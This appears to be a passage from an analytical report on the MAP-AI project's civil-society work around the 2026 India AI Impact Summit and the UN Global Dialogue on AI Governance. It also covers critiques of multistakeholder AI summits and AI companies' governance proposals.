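The Global Network Initiative (GNI) announced the project on 11 November 2025 in *Enabling multistakeholder approaches to AI governance* (2025). According to GNI's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, the two organisations had begun talking to the Indian government that March and held their first meeting in Oslo in June. Six more meetings followed between October and December, two in Barcelona and one each in Buenos Aires, Cape Town, New Delhi and Geneva. The government accredited four of the seven. In Buenos Aires, people from companies, universities, investors and civil society groups discussed what the summit should prioritise and who should take part, according to GNI's *Official India AI Impact Pre-Summit event at CELE*.

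CCG and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) also contributed to two of the summit's expert groups. GNI says the two organizations helped shape voluntary company commitments on multilingual AI, and that their talks with the government made the summit more open to outsiders. The second claim is hard to test because India had already said it wanted an inclusive summit.

In *Insights Document*, Mago and Tewari brought together what people said at these meetings, with edits and inputs from Kakkar, Mohan, Hickok and Pielemeier. The document does not dismiss long-term or existential risks from AI, but argues that governments should also track the harm AI is already doing, particularly in the Global South, and that studying today's inequalities would help with both.

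They also argue that access to AI models and data is not enough without electricity, internet connections and a way to hold someone accountable for harm. By that standard, putting a health chatbot in every clinic would not be enough if the clinics had no reliable power or patients had nowhere to complain about bad advice. Mago and Tewari want fair pay and social protection for the gig workers who label training data. They note that nurses, farmers, teachers, mediators, and the translators and editors who shape multilingual data rarely take part in setting global norms. They add that when countries build their own AI in the name of sovereignty, local communities should have a say in how it affects them.

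### Two days in New Delhi

MAP-AI helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global South, travel to the summit. The Global Network Initiative elsewhere mentions "four dozen" experts from the Global South, which is consistent with 52 if the other four came from richer countries. On 16 February, about 300 people from universities, civil society groups and funders met without governments or companies. The public event, *Reinforcements & Learning*, was the next day.

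The organisers say more than 400 people from over 55 countries came to the public event. Torsha Sarkar (2026), in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, gives 500, with about 120 speakers, and may be counting both days. GNI's breakdown by type of organisation adds up to only 360 people, of whom 40% came from civil society, 13% from government and 10% from industry. Its breakdown by region covers about 319 people, including about 98 from South Asia, 71 from North America, 56 from Africa, and 36 from Latin America and East and Southeast Asia combined. Distance and money evidently affected who came, but the event still looks far more globally mixed than the 2025 Paris summit, where most participants were American or European.

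The sponsors included Google, Amazon, Airbnb and the MacArthur Foundation, which also funds the centre. The draft programme, the Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), lists MacArthur's president and an Amazon policy director on the opening panel.

Under the draft programme, Kakkar was to moderate the plenary on Global South leadership, whose speakers included an Indian diplomat, a Dutch ambassador and Anita Gurumurthy, who runs the Indian group IT for Change. She and Pria Chetty, executive director of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, were then to co-chair a two-hour workshop on what AI safety means in different settings. The draft dates from five days before the event, and GNI's later report names no moderators or chairs. However, the Centre for Communication Governance's *Reinforcements & Learning*, a summary written afterwards, mentions three panels and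 eight workshops, as in the draft. The format evidently stayed the same, so Kakkar probably did both jobs.

*Mapping Faultlines* (Jabeen, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the plenaries of both days together without naming speakers, so readers cannot tell which remarks came from Kakkar's panel. Panellists disagreed about whether the "Global South" is a useful idea. Some said outsiders had imposed the label on very different countries. Another doubted the division between North and South, because no country has yet worked out how to design trustworthy AI.

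The panellists also argued that copying foreign laws fails, and that the European Union's AI Act and the American, Chinese and Brazilian approaches would all need changes to suit Nairobi or Dhaka. Industry representatives wanted common standards, so that a company in Nairobi would not have to satisfy a different checklist in every market. These positions conflict because each law tailored to one country adds another checklist. The industry representatives put the burden of regulation at 30 to 40% for digital businesses in some countries, but Jabeen and colleagues do not explain what this is a percentage of.

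The Centre for Communication Governance reports that speakers said countries in the Global South are moving from the margins to active agenda-setting, but GNI's report on the same event calls these countries' limited ability to shape agendas a "critical gap". Kakkar and her co-authors took the more pessimistic view a month later.

The planned speakers for the safety workshop included the head of the Frontier Model Forum (a body for companies that build the most advanced models), a Microsoft policy director and France's ambassador for digital affairs. The aim was to replace abstract talk of risk with a clearer list of harms to individuals, communities and societies. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports on two sessions, one of which was evidently this workshop.

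Speakers there contrasted two ways to regulate AI. A risk-based regulator weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, while a rights-based regulator starts from minimum protections that nobody may trade away and asks whether a use is lawful and proportionate. For example, a risk-based regulator might approve police facial recognition software once its error rate was low enough, but a rights-based one might forbid even a perfectly accurate system because it lets the police follow everyone. The speakers worried that regulators who think only about risk end up focusing on technical testing and neglecting rights, and they wanted to combine the two approaches.

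They also said developers often design safety benchmarks in isolation and then apply them everywhere, which protects people in the Global South less well. Risk-based rules assume capable regulators, which many countries lack. Yet the speakers wanted countries to harmonise their safety thresholds and report incidents across borders. Subramanian and colleagues do not explain which rules should be common and which local, and that is probably the hardest question for anyone acting on these conclusions.

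*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports the same argument from other discussions. Participants feared that too much attention to frontier risks (dangers from the most capable models) could hide the harm that biased or misleading systems already do. They suggested working together on present harms instead of waiting for everyone to agree on what "safety" means. This advice is practical but offers little help with dangers that have not yet caused harm.

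### The case against the summits

In March 2026, Kakkar and three co-authors published *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). They argue that governments increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but still keep them out of decisions. They credit India with accrediting outside events, opening the summit to the public and putting the needs of poorer countries on the agenda. But civil society groups were not allowed in on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

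Their first complaint is that the summits have no permanent secretariat or agreed way to choose hosts. Switzerland was not confirmed as the 2027 host until the New Delhi summit, which left small organisations little time to raise money and prepare. Their second complaint is that nobody checks whether governments and companies keep their promises. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, but it is voluntary. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) makes the same criticism of the declaration.

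Third, the authors say that outsiders have no clear way to get their ideas into a summit's results. A group can speak on a panel without knowing whether any official will read its proposal. Finally, the authors fear that fewer people from the Global South will take part when the next meetings move to Europe, because of the cost and because the hosts may have other priorities.

The remedies proposed by Hickok and colleagues mostly follow from the complaints. They want continuity between hosts, a way to track commitments, and a standard process for collecting and using outside contributions. They want governments, companies and civil society groups to deliberate together instead of in separate "tracks". They cite as models the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to all these groups, and NetMundial, another open process on internet policy. They also want support to go beyond paying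 for flights, so that it covers research and helps civil society groups set their own agendas. CCG and GNI set out nine priorities in a separate brief.

The article is weaker on what a share in decisions would mean. It calls for the people most affected by AI to have an "equal seat at the table", but does not explain who would choose their representatives or whether those representatives could block an agreement. Getting governments to publish draft agendas early and explain why they rejected a proposal would be much easier, and would answer the third complaint without giving anyone a veto.

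GNI's own account of the commitments on multilingual AI also suggests that outsiders had some influence in New Delhi. But that influence was over voluntary commitments led by companies, so it does little to weaken the claim about governments' decisions.

Others were more positive about the summit. In *Shaping a pro-human AI future*, Rodriguez reports that more than 600,000 people took part and sees a chance to turn the slogan "AI for All" into institutions. Research ICT Africa, Chetty's institute, argues in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) that India challenged the narrow agendas of earlier summits by treating AI as a route to development as well as a source of risk. Kakkar and her co-authors accept most of this, but they object to who made the decisions, which a large attendance does not address. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*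 describes a panellist who likewise praised the summit for not being invitation-only but criticised the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) poses a more serious challenge, arguing that the summit was too crowded to make progress on governance and that solutions will come from smaller expert or regional meetings. If so, adding people to the main negotiations could make them even less productive. Some campaigners had different doubts. Before the summit, AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asked whether groups that challenge technology companies should attend at all. Global Partners Digital, whose policy director was due to co-chair a MAP-AI workshop, called the project's aim "timely and necessary" in *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026). Three weeks later, in *The AI Governance Void* (2026), it said it had left India with "a sense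 of unease" about how close the government seemed to the companies.

There is also a case for letting governments decide among themselves, since they can make and enforce laws, and voters in democracies can remove them. Civil society groups are self-appointed and often depend on foundations or companies for money. An open process also lets in companies, which can afford far more staff than a small charity. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that industry participation, though important to policymaking, can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules towards their own interests and away from the public's.

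But companies still have access to governments when civil society is excluded. Hickok and colleagues recall that the lasting image of the summit was the prime minister hand in hand with mostly American technology executives. If governments will meet companies anyway, other groups have a good claim to similar access. This is a better argument for equal access than for sharing the final decision, which governments could still make alone and then defend to their voters.

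### Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It can discuss AI and encourage common norms but cannot make binding decisions, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). The project had spoken at a UN consultation on plans for the Dialogue in March, according to MAP-AI's *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026).

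In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published days before the meeting, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) look for lessons in the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on the internet that began more than two decades ago. They praise it for including civil society, linking technology to development, and treating access as a matter of cost, skills and local content as well as cables. They also think it was wise not to seek a global treaty or put the UN in charge of technical standards.

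They then fault the same process for producing few concrete results. The two may be connected, because a body without power cannot make anyone keep a promise. They propose that governments and companies make ambitious public commitments and that someone track them openly, which could embarrass a company that cares about its reputation. But in their March article, Kakkar and her co-authors had warned that such commitments could become "performative" without monitoring, so the proposal depends heavily on how strict the tracking is.

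Three weeks after the Dialogue, Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) assessed it in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. They praised the UN for including so many people and giving human rights a central place, but saw a "glaring lack of clarity" about the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to the summits. They put attendance at over 2,000, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries.

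*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a post by another group on the Global Network Initiative's website, credits the Dialogue with bringing long-standing complaints about the power of a few companies before governments. Hickok was harsher when speaking for herself in Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*. She said that a lack of shared objectives had long undermined international AI governance, and that the summits and the Dialogue had created few lasting ways to act together.

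In the July article, Kakkar, Hickok and Pielemeier also propose policies for governments to consider, starting from gaps that the UN's scientific panel on AI had identified. Governments could use standard categories for reporting AI incidents, so that regulators can understand failures reported in other countries, and add local categories such as election manipulation or land disputes. Companies could use a common form to report security incidents, malfunctions and misuse to governments. The three also suggest independent safety institutes, legal protection for safety researchers, regional computing centres, and small open models that work on slow networks.

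They also raise the possibility of emergency powers, such as ordering a company to pause or withdraw an AI system, with checks against abuse. This is consistent with the centre's objection that Rule 3(4) gave power without enough limits. But the three present most of these ideas as things to "explore", and a legislator would still need to know who could order a pause, on what evidence and for how long.

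The list includes cybersecurity, which barely featured in the pre-summit document. The scientific panel had found that AI makes attacks cheaper and more sophisticated. That same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that fears about cyberattacks had twice led American officials to improvise regulation that summer, over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This weakens the distinction participants drew in New Delhi between present harms and frontier risks, since the most capable models were by then a present concern.

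MAP-AI also held its own event at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July, with 180 people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)*. It and four other coalitions published recommendations for future Dialogues in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). In September, the Global Network Initiative (2026) invited people to join three working groups to develop policy proposals. It is too early to tell whether governments will adopt any of them. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the Swiss summit is planned for the same year.

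### What the companies want

By autumn, AI companies were calling for regulation too. In November 2026, Pielemeier, Kakkar, Hickok, Sudisha Mishra and Revati Vaidya published *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, which compares recent public statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They describe "a variety of proposals without clear rules", point to objections from competing companies, campaigners and governments, and conclude that inclusive governance is the most urgent need. They published the comparison behind the article online and plan to update it.

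In July, Axios had put more emphasis on agreement, reporting that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly supported the same framework, including outside testing of the most advanced models before release. Both accounts can be right, because companies can agree on outside testing without settling who does it or whether a failed test stops a release.

Kakkar and her co-authors have ties to some of the companies they compare. Kakkar sits on GNI's board with representatives of Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Google helped pay for the February event. These ties don't show that the authors treated any company leniently, and readers can check the comparison against the public statements it used.
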